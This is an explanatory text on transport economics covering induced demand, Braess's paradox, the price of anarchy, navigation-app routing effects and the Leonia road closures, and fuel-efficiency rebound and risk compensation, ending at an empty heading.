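Amedi could see which households did the extra driving because Israel collects odometer readings at compulsory annual car inspections. He linked the readings to records covering 3.2 million adults, about two-thirds of the country's total. He compared 2015 with 2019 in 2,568 neighbourhoods, and measured road capacity as the length of all traffic lanes within 10 kilometres of each neighbourhood's centre.

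In urban neighbourhoods, 1 per cent more road went with 0.75 per cent more driving, with a margin of error from roughly 0.5 to 1 per cent. There was no clear effect elsewhere, which makes sense because widening a road that is already free-flowing does not make it much quicker.

About three-quarters of the urban increase came from people owning more cars, while the annual distance per car rose only slightly. Amedi found no measurable increase in driving among households that already had a car and kept the same address and number of cars. This differs from the usual account of induced demand, in which existing drivers drive more because a road is faster.

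Households that already had one car responded most strongly, by buying another. Young couples, especially those with no children or with a child under six, also responded more than others, as did people with low to middle incomes. Amedi reasons that the poorest households could not afford another car, while the richest mostly had as many as they wanted. For a family in between, a faster drive to work could make a second car worth its cost. His household estimates imply that 10 per cent more road in an urban area would add about one car for every eighteen households.

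The estimated effect depends heavily on how Amedi measures the surrounding road network. The elasticity falls to 0.44 if he counts roads within 5 kilometres of the neighbourhood and rises to 0.94 if he counts those within 15. His analysis also probably misses most of the traffic from people who move to an area because its roads have improved, since it covers only four years and adjusts for changes in population.

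In the central areas of Jerusalem, Tel Aviv, Haifa and Be'er Sheva, his estimate is above 1, and he concludes that new roads there could make congestion worse. That conclusion goes beyond what he measured, because he assigns each car's distance to its owner's neighbourhood, wherever the car was driven, and has no record of how long trips took.

Lane length is also an imperfect measure of capacity. Duranton and Turner report that interstates account for 1.5 per cent of road length in American urban areas but 24 per cent of traffic. If Israel's new urban roads were also larger and faster than average, one per cent more lane length might mean two per cent more capacity. Traffic could then grow by 1.3 per cent and still move faster than before. An estimate above 1 is a reason to check speeds, but it does not by itself show that congestion got worse.

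### Does car ownership answer Anas?

Amedi believes that it does, because in his model of identical residents, new car owners use up the whole gain.

Anas accepts that widening a road will not reduce travel time if demand is perfectly elastic, as it is for the identical residents in Amedi's model. His assumption of inelastic demand would not apply to those residents, so the model does not refute his reasoning.

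Israeli families do not fit the model very well, though. A couple in their early thirties with one car responds much more strongly than most other households. When households differ like this, some will buy a car after a small improvement in travel time and others only after a large one. As more people buy cars, it takes a larger time saving to persuade the next buyer, so the road must remain at least a little faster than before. Amedi's main urban estimate of 0.75 is consistent with this and with Anas's claim that the elasticity must be below 1.

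Amedi has a strong argument against low estimates of the response. If the urban roads in his data behaved like the busier road in the earlier example, an elasticity of 0.75 would require travel demand to be about twice as responsive as Anas's figure for Boston. Car purchases could account for much of the difference, and a study of only existing car owners would miss them.

The argument also suggests that new roads should relieve congestion better where nearly everyone has a car. The United States had 658 vehicles per thousand people in 1983, 795 in 2003 and 913 in 2023. Amedi expects that repeating Duranton and Turner's study with recent data would give an elasticity below 1, because fewer households now lack a car. He notes that Duranton and Turner's estimates declined over the years they studied.

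Some of his Israeli results support this prediction. His two densest groups of neighbourhoods were about equally congested, but the densest had fewer cars per adult (0.49, compared with 0.55) and a larger response to new roads. However, the two groups also differed in many other ways, including how easily people could manage without a car.

The weak response outside Israel's cities is less useful as evidence about America. More people own cars in those areas, but the roads are also much emptier, and either fact could explain why extra capacity had little effect. In a congested American suburb where almost every adult drives, residents may not need more cars, but they can still drive further, businesses can send out more vans, and new residents can move in. Amedi's prediction is plausible, but confirming it would require studying such places directly.

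Amedi argues that cities where many people still use public transport should not try to improve citywide travel by car and public transport at the same time, because new roads will persuade passengers to buy cars. His evidence shows that this is a real risk for large road programmes in dense cities, but not that every new road would have the same effect. He also allows for individual road and public transport projects.

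### Is a refilled road a failure?

If a road fills with new drivers, people at least want to use it. To decide whether it was worth building, an economist has to compare what those drivers gain with the delay they cause everyone else.

The method goes back to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who in 1844 was studying how tolls reduced a road's usefulness to the public. It ranks everyone who might make a trip by the most they would pay for it. Anyone who would pay more than the actual price gains the difference, which economists call *consumer surplus*. On a congested road, much of what a traveller gives up to make the trip is time.

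Suppose 1,000 people drive to work along a road every morning and the trip takes thirty minutes. Widening the road would cut the trip to twenty minutes if no one else started driving, but 200 more people do, and it settles at twenty-four. The original drivers each save six minutes, and by the rule of a half the newcomers gain half that on average, or three minutes each.

| Effect each morning | Calculation | Hours |
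|---|---|---|
| Saving if traffic had not changed | 1,000 drivers × 10 minutes | 167 |
| Delay caused by the new drivers | 1,000 drivers × 4 minutes | −67 |
| Gain to the new drivers | 200 drivers × 3 minutes | 10 |
| Total benefit | | 110 |

The new drivers gain 10 hours between them but add 67 hours to the original drivers' journeys. This reduces the road's benefit by about a third, but the road still saves 110 hours every morning. Whether it was worth building depends on its cost. If the cost was equivalent to 90 hours a morning, the road is still worthwhile. If it was 120, planners who ignored the new drivers would have expected a surplus of 47 hours, but the public would have lost 10. SACTRA likewise noted that in official appraisals, a moderate error in a scheme's benefits can become a very large error in the surplus left after subtracting its cost.

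The calculation leaves out pollution, noise and accidents, which new traffic can also increase. It values everyone's time equally, much as British appraisals do when they use a national average. Goodwin notes that this gives affluent drivers' time less weight, and poorer drivers' time more, than their willingness to pay would imply. The rule of a half is exact only if the demand curve is a straight line, so a large change in travel time may require a more precise calculation.

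If the trip went all the way back to thirty minutes, there would be no time saving to halve, so the rule would put the new drivers' benefit at zero. Perfectly elastic demand implies that hundreds of people could choose to make a trip and gain nothing from it. In Amedi's simplest model, the wider road carries more people, but those who buy cars after the widening are exactly as well off as they were without them. Existing owners gain nothing either, because their trips take as long as before.

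Real travellers differ in how much they value a trip, so a useful road normally provides some benefit even after traffic has grown. Goodwin notes that this benefit may be too small to justify the cost.

If enough people return to the busiest hour, the trip at that time may become as slow as it was before the widening. The nurse who used to leave home at half past six may then spend longer in traffic than she did before, but she has chosen the later start because it suits her better. An appraisal based only on travel time would record a loss for her. To count her gain, planners would have to value when people can travel as well as how long the trip takes.

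Extra use does not always cause this much trouble. According to Goodwin, public transport operators generally welcome the passengers that a better service attracts, although overcrowding can be a problem. A new passenger on an uncongested train can benefit without slowing anyone else's journey. A new driver on a crowded road delays everyone behind her and, without a congestion charge, has no financial reason to consider that delay.

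## Networks where each user's best choice slows everyone

A new road can also fail to speed up travel even if it attracts no extra trips. The same people make the same journeys at the same hour, but some of them change their route, and the new pattern of traffic can make every trip slower.

### User equilibrium and system optimum

Suppose 1,000 people drive into a town every morning. The ring road takes 60 minutes however many people use it. The direct road takes 0.06 minutes for every car on it, so it takes 30 minutes with 500 cars and 60 with all 1,000. As long as anybody is on the ring road, the direct road is quicker, so everyone ends up on the direct road and spends an hour on the trip. If half of them took the ring road instead, their trip would still take an hour, and the other half would arrive in 30 minutes.

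The English economist Arthur Pigou used two roads to make this point in 1920. In 1952 the British traffic researcher John Wardrop described a state that drivers settle into, where all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route would be quicker. Transport researchers call this the *user equilibrium*. The *system optimum* is the pattern of traffic with the lowest total travel time. In this example, the average trip takes 60 minutes at the user equilibrium and 45 at the system optimum.

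The two differ because drivers count their own time but not the delay they cause. When 800 cars are on the direct road, one more driver spends 48 minutes there, 12 fewer than on the ring road. But her car adds 0.06 minutes to each of the other 800 trips, for a total delay of 48 minutes.

### Braess's shortcut

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can worsen this problem enough to slow everyone down. In a common version of his example, 4,000 people drive from Start to End, passing through either A or B. The road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes T/100. Half the drivers take each route, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

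Now the council opens a road from A to B that takes almost no time to cross. The first driver to use it reaches A in 20 minutes and gets from B to End in another 20, so she saves 25 minutes. Others copy her. When 2,500 people use the shortcut and the other 1,500 still take the old route through B, the road from B to End carries all 4,000 cars and takes 40 minutes. The shortcut route now takes 65 minutes, as long as the trip took before the new road opened, but the old route through B takes 85, so the remaining drivers switch too. Once everyone uses the shortcut, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either old route would take 85.

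A planner who assumed every driver would save as much time as the first would have forecast a 40-minute trip. Measured against that forecast, the offset share is 1.6. On a single road, a balancing loop cannot make the trip slower than it was before the widening, because the extra drivers come only because the widening saves time. On Braess's network, drivers compare the shortcut with the current travel times on the old routes, and each driver who takes the shortcut makes an old route slower.

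The outcome depends on how many people are driving.

| Drivers | Minutes without the shortcut | Minutes with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 |

The same road shortens each trip by 15 minutes when 2,000 people drive and lengthens it by 15 when 4,000 do. If a council opened it while traffic was light, it could speed up trips at first and then slow them down as the town grew. Above 9,000 drivers, nobody would use it. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, cite a proof that in any network where travel times rise with traffic, a new road that causes the paradox at one level of traffic will go unused at a high enough level. In Braess's own example, the new road lengthened each of six cars' trips from 83 units of time to 92.

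Evidence from real streets comes mostly from closures. After road investments in Stuttgart in 1969, traffic did not improve until the city closed a section of new road. When New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, congestion in the area fell. Both cases fit Braess's account, but people may also have made fewer trips. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the city's other bridges carried more cars, but fewer cars crossed the bridges in total. To show that a closure eased traffic by rerouting drivers, researchers would have to establish that just as many people were still driving.

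### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* is total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum. For the ring road and the direct road, it is 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it is never higher than 4/3 in a network where travel time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. Perfect routing in such a network could therefore save at most a quarter of total travel time.

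Real congestion rises more steeply. If the time on the direct road rose with the fourth power of traffic and still reached 60 minutes with 1,000 cars, the ratio would be 2.15.

On Braess's network, the system optimum puts 500 drivers on the shortcut. Their trip takes 45 minutes and everyone else's takes 67.5, an average of 64.7, so the price of anarchy is 1.24. Bittihn and Schadschneider point out that Braess defined the optimum differently, as the distribution of traffic that makes the slowest route in use as quick as possible. On this network, that leaves the shortcut empty and gives everyone a 65-minute trip. The choice between these definitions is about fairness, since the lower average adds 2.5 minutes to 3,500 drivers' trips so that 500 can save 20 minutes.

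Keeping drivers at the optimum is also hard. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2016) proposes that satellite-navigation software recommend socially optimal routes to all drivers. On Braess's network, any one of the 3,500 drivers could cut more than 22 minutes from her trip by ignoring that advice.

### How a wider road can slow the train

The Downs–Thomson paradox can slow train passengers as well as drivers. Suppose 1,000 people travel to work and x of them drive. The drive takes 10 + 0.05x minutes. The train takes 20 + 0.02x minutes including the wait, because the railway runs fewer trains when it has fewer passengers. People switch until both take equally long, which happens when 333 people drive and every trip takes 26.7 minutes.

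The highway authority then adds a quarter to the road's capacity, so the drive takes 10 + 0.04x minutes. If nobody changed their habits, drivers would save 3.3 minutes. Instead, passengers leave the train until 500 people are driving, and the trip takes 30 minutes for everyone. The drive is now 3.3 minutes longer than before the expansion instead of 3.3 minutes shorter, so the offset share is 2.

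Road congestion explains only part of this. If the railway had kept its old timetable, the train would still have taken 26.7 minutes, and drivers would have joined the road until driving took just as long, with 417 of them on it. That would have erased the whole gain but left nobody worse off than before. The backfire comes from the reinforcing loop in which losing passengers leads the railway to run fewer trains.

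Building still more road makes things worse before it makes them better.

| Road capacity | Drivers | Minutes for every traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 333 | 26.7 |
| 1.25 times | 500 | 30 |
| 1.67 times | 1,000 | 40 |
| 3 times | 1,000 | 26.7 |
| 4 times | 1,000 | 22.5 |

The trip gets longer until the train has lost all its passengers. After that, adding road capacity shortens the trip, but the authority has to triple the road's original capacity just to get back to 26.7 minutes.

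The same loop would multiply the benefit of a better railway. If the railway cut five minutes from the train trip, the number of drivers would fall to 167 and everybody would save 8.3 minutes, including those who still drove. In this example the system optimum is for everyone to take the train, and the trip would then last 20 minutes. The wider road raises the price of anarchy from 1.33 to 1.5. It can exceed Roughgarden and Tardos's limit of 4/3, which applies only when extra users never make a route quicker, because extra passengers make this train quicker.

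All of this depends on how the railway responds when passengers leave. A subsidised operator may keep its timetable, and on an overcrowded line the remaining passengers get more room. Amedi's finding that people in Israel's cities bought more cars when roads expanded is consistent with the first step of the loop. It does not show that buses or trains then got worse, which the paradox also requires.

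### Apps that change the traffic they measure

Before navigation apps, drivers mostly followed road signs, which cities put up according to their traffic plans, as Cabannes (2022) explains in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*. An app uses the speeds and positions of its users' phones to estimate the travel time on each road, then offers each driver the quickest route. Drivers who follow this advice change the travel times the app measures next.

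Suppose Braess's shortcut is a back street that nobody knows about until an app shows it. The 4,000 drivers and the road times are the same as before. Everyone with the app takes the shortcut, and the others split evenly between the old routes.

| App users | Minutes for app users | Minutes for everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
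| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

With 500 users, the app happens to produce the system optimum. Beyond 1,000, the average trip is longer than it was without the app, and beyond 2,500, even the app's users are worse off than when nobody had it. But at every level of use, a driver without the app would save at least five minutes by installing it, so adoption does not stop at 500.

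*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) models groups of drivers who each take the quickest route they know. The paradox occurs when drivers who learn about more roads end up with longer trips themselves. Braess's original paradox is the special case in which everyone learns about a new road at once.

Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out which street layouts make the paradox impossible, whatever the travel times. These layouts have one or more stages in a row, and within each stage every route includes at least one street that no other route uses. Braess's network fails this test if cars can use the shortcut in both directions, as the model allows. Two routes then share the shortcut, and each of their other streets also belongs to one of the old routes, so neither has a street of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that few real road networks would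 pass. Failing the test means only that some set of travel times would produce the paradox, and the actual times on those streets may be quite different.

Cabannes found that, on Braess-type networks, rising app use made everyone's trip quicker in one scenario and slower in another. He also showed that the average time a driver could still save by changing route falls steadily as more drivers use apps. That average is a poor guide to whether the apps are helping. On the network with the hidden shortcut, it falls from 25 minutes to zero as everyone gets the app, while the trip grows from 65 minutes to 80.

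Bittihn and Schadschneider tested whether the paradox still occurs when drivers have imperfect information, as real drivers do. They simulated cars that move forward one space at a time and wait when the next space is full. In some simulations, drivers chose routes based on their own past trips, and in others they received predictions like those of an app. With both kinds of information, traffic settled at the user equilibrium, including in cases where the new road made everyone slower. In light traffic, the new road still helped.

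### Simulated cities

The I-210 freeway runs through Pasadena, near Los Angeles. In *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017) modelled 27,500 vehicles an hour travelling along the freeway or along main streets to its north and south. Without navigation apps, most drivers stayed on the freeway even though the streets were quicker. As app use rose, more drivers moved to the streets, and once it reached about 17 per cent, all three routes took equally long. Those streets have traffic lights and stop signs, and their designers never planned for commuters leaving a freeway.

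Residents can lose even when drivers gain. Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) quotes a model of Los Angeles by Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, in which the total distance driven fell as more drivers followed routing apps. But traffic on low-capacity streets rose by a large percentage, because those streets had carried so little before. A transport department that tracked total distance would record an improvement even as residential streets became jammed.

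Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome for *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities*. They used GPS records from private vehicles to estimate where people drive, and took routes from services including Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They then raised the share of drivers who followed a service from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points, and repeated each simulation ten times.

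When everyone followed a service's routes, cars used 12 to 14 per cent fewer road segments in Florence, 4 to 7 per cent fewer in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent fewer in Rome. The services tended to give the same route to everybody making the same trip. As adoption grew from low levels, the number of segments in use rose very slightly until adoption reached roughly 25 to 50 per cent, depending on the city and the service.

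The effect on carbon dioxide emissions varied more between cities. In heavy traffic, emissions fell by about 27 per cent in Florence when 70 to 80 per cent of drivers used a service, and the benefit shrank at higher adoption rates. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom achieved their largest reductions, of 19 to 22 per cent, when everyone used them. In Rome, the best adoption rate ranged from 20 to 70 per cent and reduced emissions by only 3.3 per cent on average. Four of the six services there eventually raised emissions above their starting level, by up to 9 per cent for Bing Maps. This happened only in Rome, although high adoption concentrated traffic in all three cities. TomTom's fuel-saving routes showed much the same pattern as the others.

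Traffic may be less concentrated in reality than in the simulations. Cornacchia and colleagues asked the services for routes based on typical past traffic, so the advice did not change when the simulated roads filled up. A live app would detect the jam and send some cars elsewhere. The simulations measure the effect of many drivers receiving similar advice, but they leave out the feedback from traffic to later advice. The researchers name this feedback as the next step for their work.

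Apps spread traffic out in the Pasadena model and concentrate it in the Italian simulations. Much of the difference comes from what the modellers assumed about drivers without an app. In the Pasadena model, those drivers mostly stay on the freeway, so anyone with an app finds half-empty streets beside it. In the Italian simulations, they take randomly varied versions of the fastest route, so they are already spread across the city before the apps bring them together. Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane (2022), in *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems*, built a model of the San Francisco Bay Area that can run a day of 19 million trips in about three minutes. It also relies on an assumption about these drivers, which is that everyone who doesn't reroute takes the route that would be quickest on empty roads. Even with faster computers, researchers still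 have to find out how people drive without an app.

Navigation apps are most likely to help while few drivers use them. A small number of informed drivers can use spare room on quieter roads without filling them, and the drivers who stay on the main road benefit too. This happens at first in the Pasadena model, and emissions in all three Italian cities fell while adoption was low. In Braess's network, however, the hidden shortcut hurts drivers without the app from the start.

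Google Maps has more than two billion users a month, according to *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023), although that figure doesn't show how many trips follow its advice. The paper models two routes with limited capacity and finds that when many drivers use a navigation app and follow its advice, the average trip can get longer. Some cars can also end up queuing at the start, even though the two routes together have room for all of them. The app keeps recommending the shorter route after it is full because it compares travel times on the two routes without counting the queue to get in. A real app with data on the queue would probably do better.

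### Advice based on old data

Travel times are always slightly out of date by the time a driver acts on them. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, studied the effect of this delay on two identical roads. Drivers mostly pick whichever road was quicker when the app last measured it. Any imbalance between the roads dies away if the delay is short, but if it is long, drivers keep choosing the road that used to be quicker until it is the more crowded one, and then too many of them switch back. Beyond a critical delay, the swings grow until both roads jam, even though together they could have carried all the traffic. The same kind of overshoot occurs on a single road when too many drivers react to the same travel time.

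Krall and colleagues found two ways to reduce the swings. First, an app can report an average over a longer period, so that drivers respond less to a brief peak. This helps when the data are old but makes the swings worse when the data are nearly current, because averaging adds delay. Second, the app can give the information to only some drivers, since those without it do not join the rush from one road to the other.

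Two identical roads are an unfair test of whether apps are useful, because drivers would divide evenly between them without advice. Krall and colleagues found that up-to-date information did improve traffic in their larger simulation, a grid of streets that were not all alike.

### Counts from real roads

The I-210 also provides some of the best field evidence. Cabannes reports that the number of cars leaving the freeway at one exit in Arcadia, east of Pasadena, during weekday peak hours tripled between March 2014 and March 2017. From the first half of 2014 to the first half of 2015, evening trips on alternative routes through local streets became about 20 per cent slower, while freeway trips took about as long as before. On one day in March 2014 that he examined in detail, the freeway was quicker at the start and end of the peak, and the local routes took the same time as the freeway when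 it was most congested.

The simulations predict this, but Cabannes calls apps only a likely cause. A detector at an exit counts cars without recording where they are going, so its counts cannot distinguish people taking a shortcut from people going home. He also suspects flaws in some of the 2014 data. Regular commuters might have discovered the side streets without an app, and more people may have been driving in the area by 2017. Ruling out these other explanations would require records of whole trips, which he did not have, or an experiment on live traffic such as the Google Maps field experiment of 2026.

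Travel times from TomTom offer indirect evidence that congestion depends partly on how many routes drivers can spread across. In *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks*, Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) scored trips in 56 cities by how many reasonably quick routes each one had and how little those routes overlapped. Among trips with scores near zero, 12.5 per cent were severely congested, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with scores near the maximum of ten. In ordinary traffic, the scores had no such relationship with congestion. The scores describe the routes that exist, whether or not anyone drives them, so the study does not show that apps cause congestion, but it suggests that sending everyone the same way adds the most delay at the busiest times.

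### Leonia, New Jersey

The borough of Leonia lies a mile or two from the George Washington Bridge, which carries traffic into New York. Drivers had used it as a detour for decades, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). The borough's police chief, Tom Rowe, said apps such as Waze had made this much worse by regularly sending thousands of cars a day through the town, which had 18 police officers. In January 2018 the borough barred non-residents from many of its streets during rush hours. BTPM (2018) put the number of restricted streets at 60.

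Waze changed its maps to show the closures, Rowe said in a report carried by the Butler Eagle. By February, local businesses were complaining that the restrictions had driven away customers, and the borough was preparing less forbidding signs, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018).

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove through Leonia on her way home, sued the borough, and the state took her side. A judge struck the rule down because Leonia had not obtained the state's permission, according to Fox 5 New York's *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*. He also told the borough to notify Waze and the other apps that the streets were open. The borough's attorney told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ban. If traffic fell while it was in place, the signs and the altered maps must have been enough to deter drivers.

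New Jersey's traffic counts suggest that navigation apps did not cause the congestion in Leonia, a town researchers often cite as proof that they can. Cornacchia and colleagues, for example, write that apps caused such congestion there in 2017 that residents could not get out of their driveways. The state's transport commissioner rejected a further set of Leonia's ordinances in 2020, and an appeals court upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). She accepted that the town had complicated rush-hour traffic, but found that drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge were not the cause. Leonia was still relying on a 1998 traffic study, which predated navigation apps on phones by years.

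The court's opinion gives no dates or figures for the state's counts, and the judges considered only whether the commissioner had acted reasonably. The counts may have missed the worst days, when an accident on the bridge sent drivers looking for another route. But Leonia never produced a comparison of traffic on its streets before and after the apps arrived, so nobody can say how much of it the apps caused.

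## When users take the gain in another form: energy and safety

A driver who switches to a car that burns less fuel pays less per kilometre, and she keeps that saving even if other drivers switch too, though she can use it to drive further. Similarly, a driver with better brakes can give up some of the added safety by driving faster. Users benefit from both changes, but fuel use or deaths fall by less than the designer expected.

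### Why the loss equals the elasticity

Energy economists define the *rebound effect* as one minus the ratio of actual to potential energy savings, where potential savings are what an improvement would save if nobody changed their behaviour. The rebound effect is therefore the same as the offset share.

Suppose a new car needs one per cent less fuel per kilometre. If the price of fuel stays the same, each kilometre costs the owner one per cent less in fuel, and she drives e per cent further. Here e is the elasticity of driving with respect to its fuel cost, again without the minus sign. Her fuel use is distance multiplied by fuel per kilometre, so it falls by 1 − e per cent. The potential saving was one per cent, which makes the rebound

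1 − (1 − e) / 1 = e

People also drive more when roads become faster, but the resulting congestion limits this induced traffic. Driving further does not make a car burn more fuel per kilometre, so nothing similar limits the extra driving that follows a gain in fuel efficiency, and the rebound exceeds 1 whenever e exceeds 1.

The table describes a driver who covers 10,000 kilometres a year on 800 litres of fuel, then switches to a car that uses 20 per cent less per kilometre.

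| e | Kilometres a year | Litres a year | Share of the saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 640 | 0% |
| 0.12 | 10,271 | 657 | 11% |
| 0.32 | 10,740 | 687 | 30% |
| 1 | 12,500 | 800 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 13,975 | 894 | 159% |

The losses differ slightly from e because a cut of 20 per cent is too large for the small-change formula to be exact.

### How much further people drive

Two of those elasticities come from an OECD working paper, *The Rebound Effect in Road Transport*, which pooled 1,138 estimates from 76 studies. The average rebound was about 12 per cent in the short run and 32 per cent in the long run. A later journal article with the same title used 1,120 estimates from 74 studies and found slightly lower averages of 10 to 12 per cent in the short run and 26 to 29 per cent in the long run.

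The estimates vary widely around these averages. Some of the variation reflects real differences in income and petrol prices. A driver who hardly notices what she spends on petrol presumably has little reason to drive further when each kilometre gets cheaper. But much of the variation comes from which statistical method the researchers used and which elasticity they measured.

That last choice matters because most studies estimate elasticities from existing statistics instead of observing what people do after efficiency improves. According to UKERC, the UK Energy Research Centre, these elasticities can stand in for the rebound effect only under certain assumptions. One is that people respond to a lower cost per kilometre in the same way whether fuel became cheaper or the car became more efficient.

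Stapleton (2015) tested that assumption with 108 statistical models of driving in Great Britain from 1970 to 2011. Models based on fuel prices or the fuel cost of driving gave a rebound of 9 to 36 per cent, with a mean of about 19 per cent. Models based on fuel efficiency itself gave little evidence of a long-run rebound.

Drivers may pay more attention to fuel prices than to their cars' efficiency. Another explanation is that average efficiency changes slowly, which makes its effect hard to detect in four decades of national totals. If inattention is the reason, the averages in the pooled studies overestimate the rebound from a fuel-efficiency standard. Either way, the evidence for cars points to a partial loss of the expected savings. *The Rebound Effect* (2012) puts the usual range for transport at 5 to 30 per cent, even in the long term, and describes a backfire as extremely unlikely.

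### Where the saved money goes

The extra kilometres are the *direct rebound*, meaning greater use of the thing that became cheaper to run. At £1.50 a litre, the driver in the table still spends about £169 a year less on fuel, even after driving further. The *indirect rebound* is the energy it takes to make or use whatever she buys with that money.

Its size depends on what she buys. If she spends the £169 on goods that take the energy of a tenth of a litre of fuel per pound spent, she uses the equivalent of another 17 litres, and the total rebound rises from 30 to 40 per cent. If she spends it on a cheap flight that burns half a litre per pound of the fare, the total reaches 82 per cent. If the efficient car cost more to buy, she has less left to spend.

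The *economy-wide rebound* also includes the effects on everyone else. When millions of drivers buy less petrol, its price may fall, and other people may then buy more of it. Cheaper transport also lowers the cost of producing and delivering goods, which can lead firms to make more of them.

Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed attempts to measure this total. They concluded that it may cancel more than half of the energy savings expected from efficiency improvements. They also found that the models behind global energy scenarios leave out many causes of rebound, so those scenarios may underestimate how fast energy demand will grow.

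These estimates are much less reliable than the ones for driving. Researchers can compare thousands of drivers who face different fuel costs, but they can't compare the world economy with one in which efficiency stayed the same. Some therefore simulate an economy with and without the improvement, and their results depend on how easily they assume firms can replace labour or machinery with energy. Others use historical statistics, in which efficiency, incomes and prices all changed together.

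Brockway and colleagues acknowledge that the studies differ greatly in their methods, their assumptions and the kinds of rebound they include, but they are reassured that the results broadly agree. That agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from independent measurements, because simulations can share a mistaken assumption.

The University of Sussex's *Why 'rebound effects' may cut energy savings in half* (2021) suggests that large rebounds may explain why energy use and economic output have risen so closely together. But people also heat more rooms and buy more appliances as they get richer, regardless of efficiency, so this link is weak evidence of the size of the rebound.

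### Jevons and the coal question

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons claimed that using coal more efficiently increases the amount a country burns. He worried that Britain would run out of cheap coal and wanted to show that better engines and furnaces would not prevent it. The claim became known as *Jevons's paradox*, and the effect it describes is now called a backfire.

In the Scottish iron industry, one of Jevons's examples, the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863, while total coal use rose tenfold. Output must therefore have grown about thirtyfold. This was a backfire only if the industry would have burned less coal with its old furnaces, meaning its output would have grown less than tenfold. Railways and shipyards would have needed much more iron anyway, and Jevons's totals don't show how much of the growth was due to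 cheaper production.

A backfire is most plausible where energy makes up a large share of a product's cost and buyers respond strongly to the product's price. If coal accounts for half the cost of iron, using one per cent less coal per ton lowers the cost by half a per cent. Sales must then rise by more than one per cent for total coal use to increase, so the elasticity of demand for iron has to be above 2. If coal accounts for only a twentieth of the cost, the elasticity has to be above 20, which is hard to believe for any ordinary product.

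New uses can push demand that far. More efficient steam engines made steam power affordable far from any coalfield, which brought in customers who had not burned coal for power before. But a household that already keeps its rooms comfortably warm has little use for more heat, however cheap it gets. Car travel in a rich country is closer to the second case, since most people who want to drive already do and every extra trip takes up their time.

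### Who gains from the extra driving

The 740 extra kilometres in the table are worth about £9 a year to the driver by the rule of a half, since each kilometre now costs her 2.4 pence less in fuel. Those kilometres also add to congestion, pollution and the risk of accidents. *Welfare Implications of the Rebound Effect From More Energy Efficient Passenger Cars* (2017) compared these costs with the benefits of the extra driving in many countries, and the costs were greater in most of them. The net harm was worse in countries with some combination of cheap petrol, heavy congestion and costly accidents.

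Fuel tax probably explains part of that pattern. If the driver pays tax on the extra fuel, the government receives some compensation for the harm she causes. Where the tax is low, it does not take much harm to outweigh the £9 of private benefit and leave society as a whole worse off. A government that judged the new cars only by the fuel they saved would miss this, because its fuel statistics do not include the extra congestion and accidents.

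### Safer cars and faster drivers

Accidents can also increase because people feel better protected. Suppose a device cuts a driver's chance of dying in any given crash by 20 per cent. If she then drives so much faster that she has 25 per cent more crashes, her overall risk of death is unchanged, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If she also hits 25 per cent more pedestrians, they are worse off, because the device does not protect them. Researchers call this response *risk compensation*, or offsetting behaviour.

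The American economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of the safety devices that the US government had begun to require in cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them. Peltzman analysed national trends and concluded that drivers' behaviour had offset nearly all of this benefit. He found evidence that the rules had saved some people inside cars but had increased pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents.

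National totals are a poor way to detect this because they mix people in newly regulated cars with people in old ones and with motorcyclists, whom the rules did not protect. The conclusion also rests on a forecast of how many people would have died without the rules, so an error in the forecast can be mistaken for a change in driving. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used trends over time and found some offsetting, but the devices' benefits far outweighed it.

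In a later interview, Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He also said his critics accept the basic theory but disagree about the size of the response in particular cases.

According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most later tests did find some offsetting, but those tests also used totals for whole countries or states. Winston and colleagues therefore looked at individual drivers, and found that airbags and anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to make quicker trips. Serious crashes are rare, though, so a study of individuals can easily miss a real benefit.

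### A thermostat for risk

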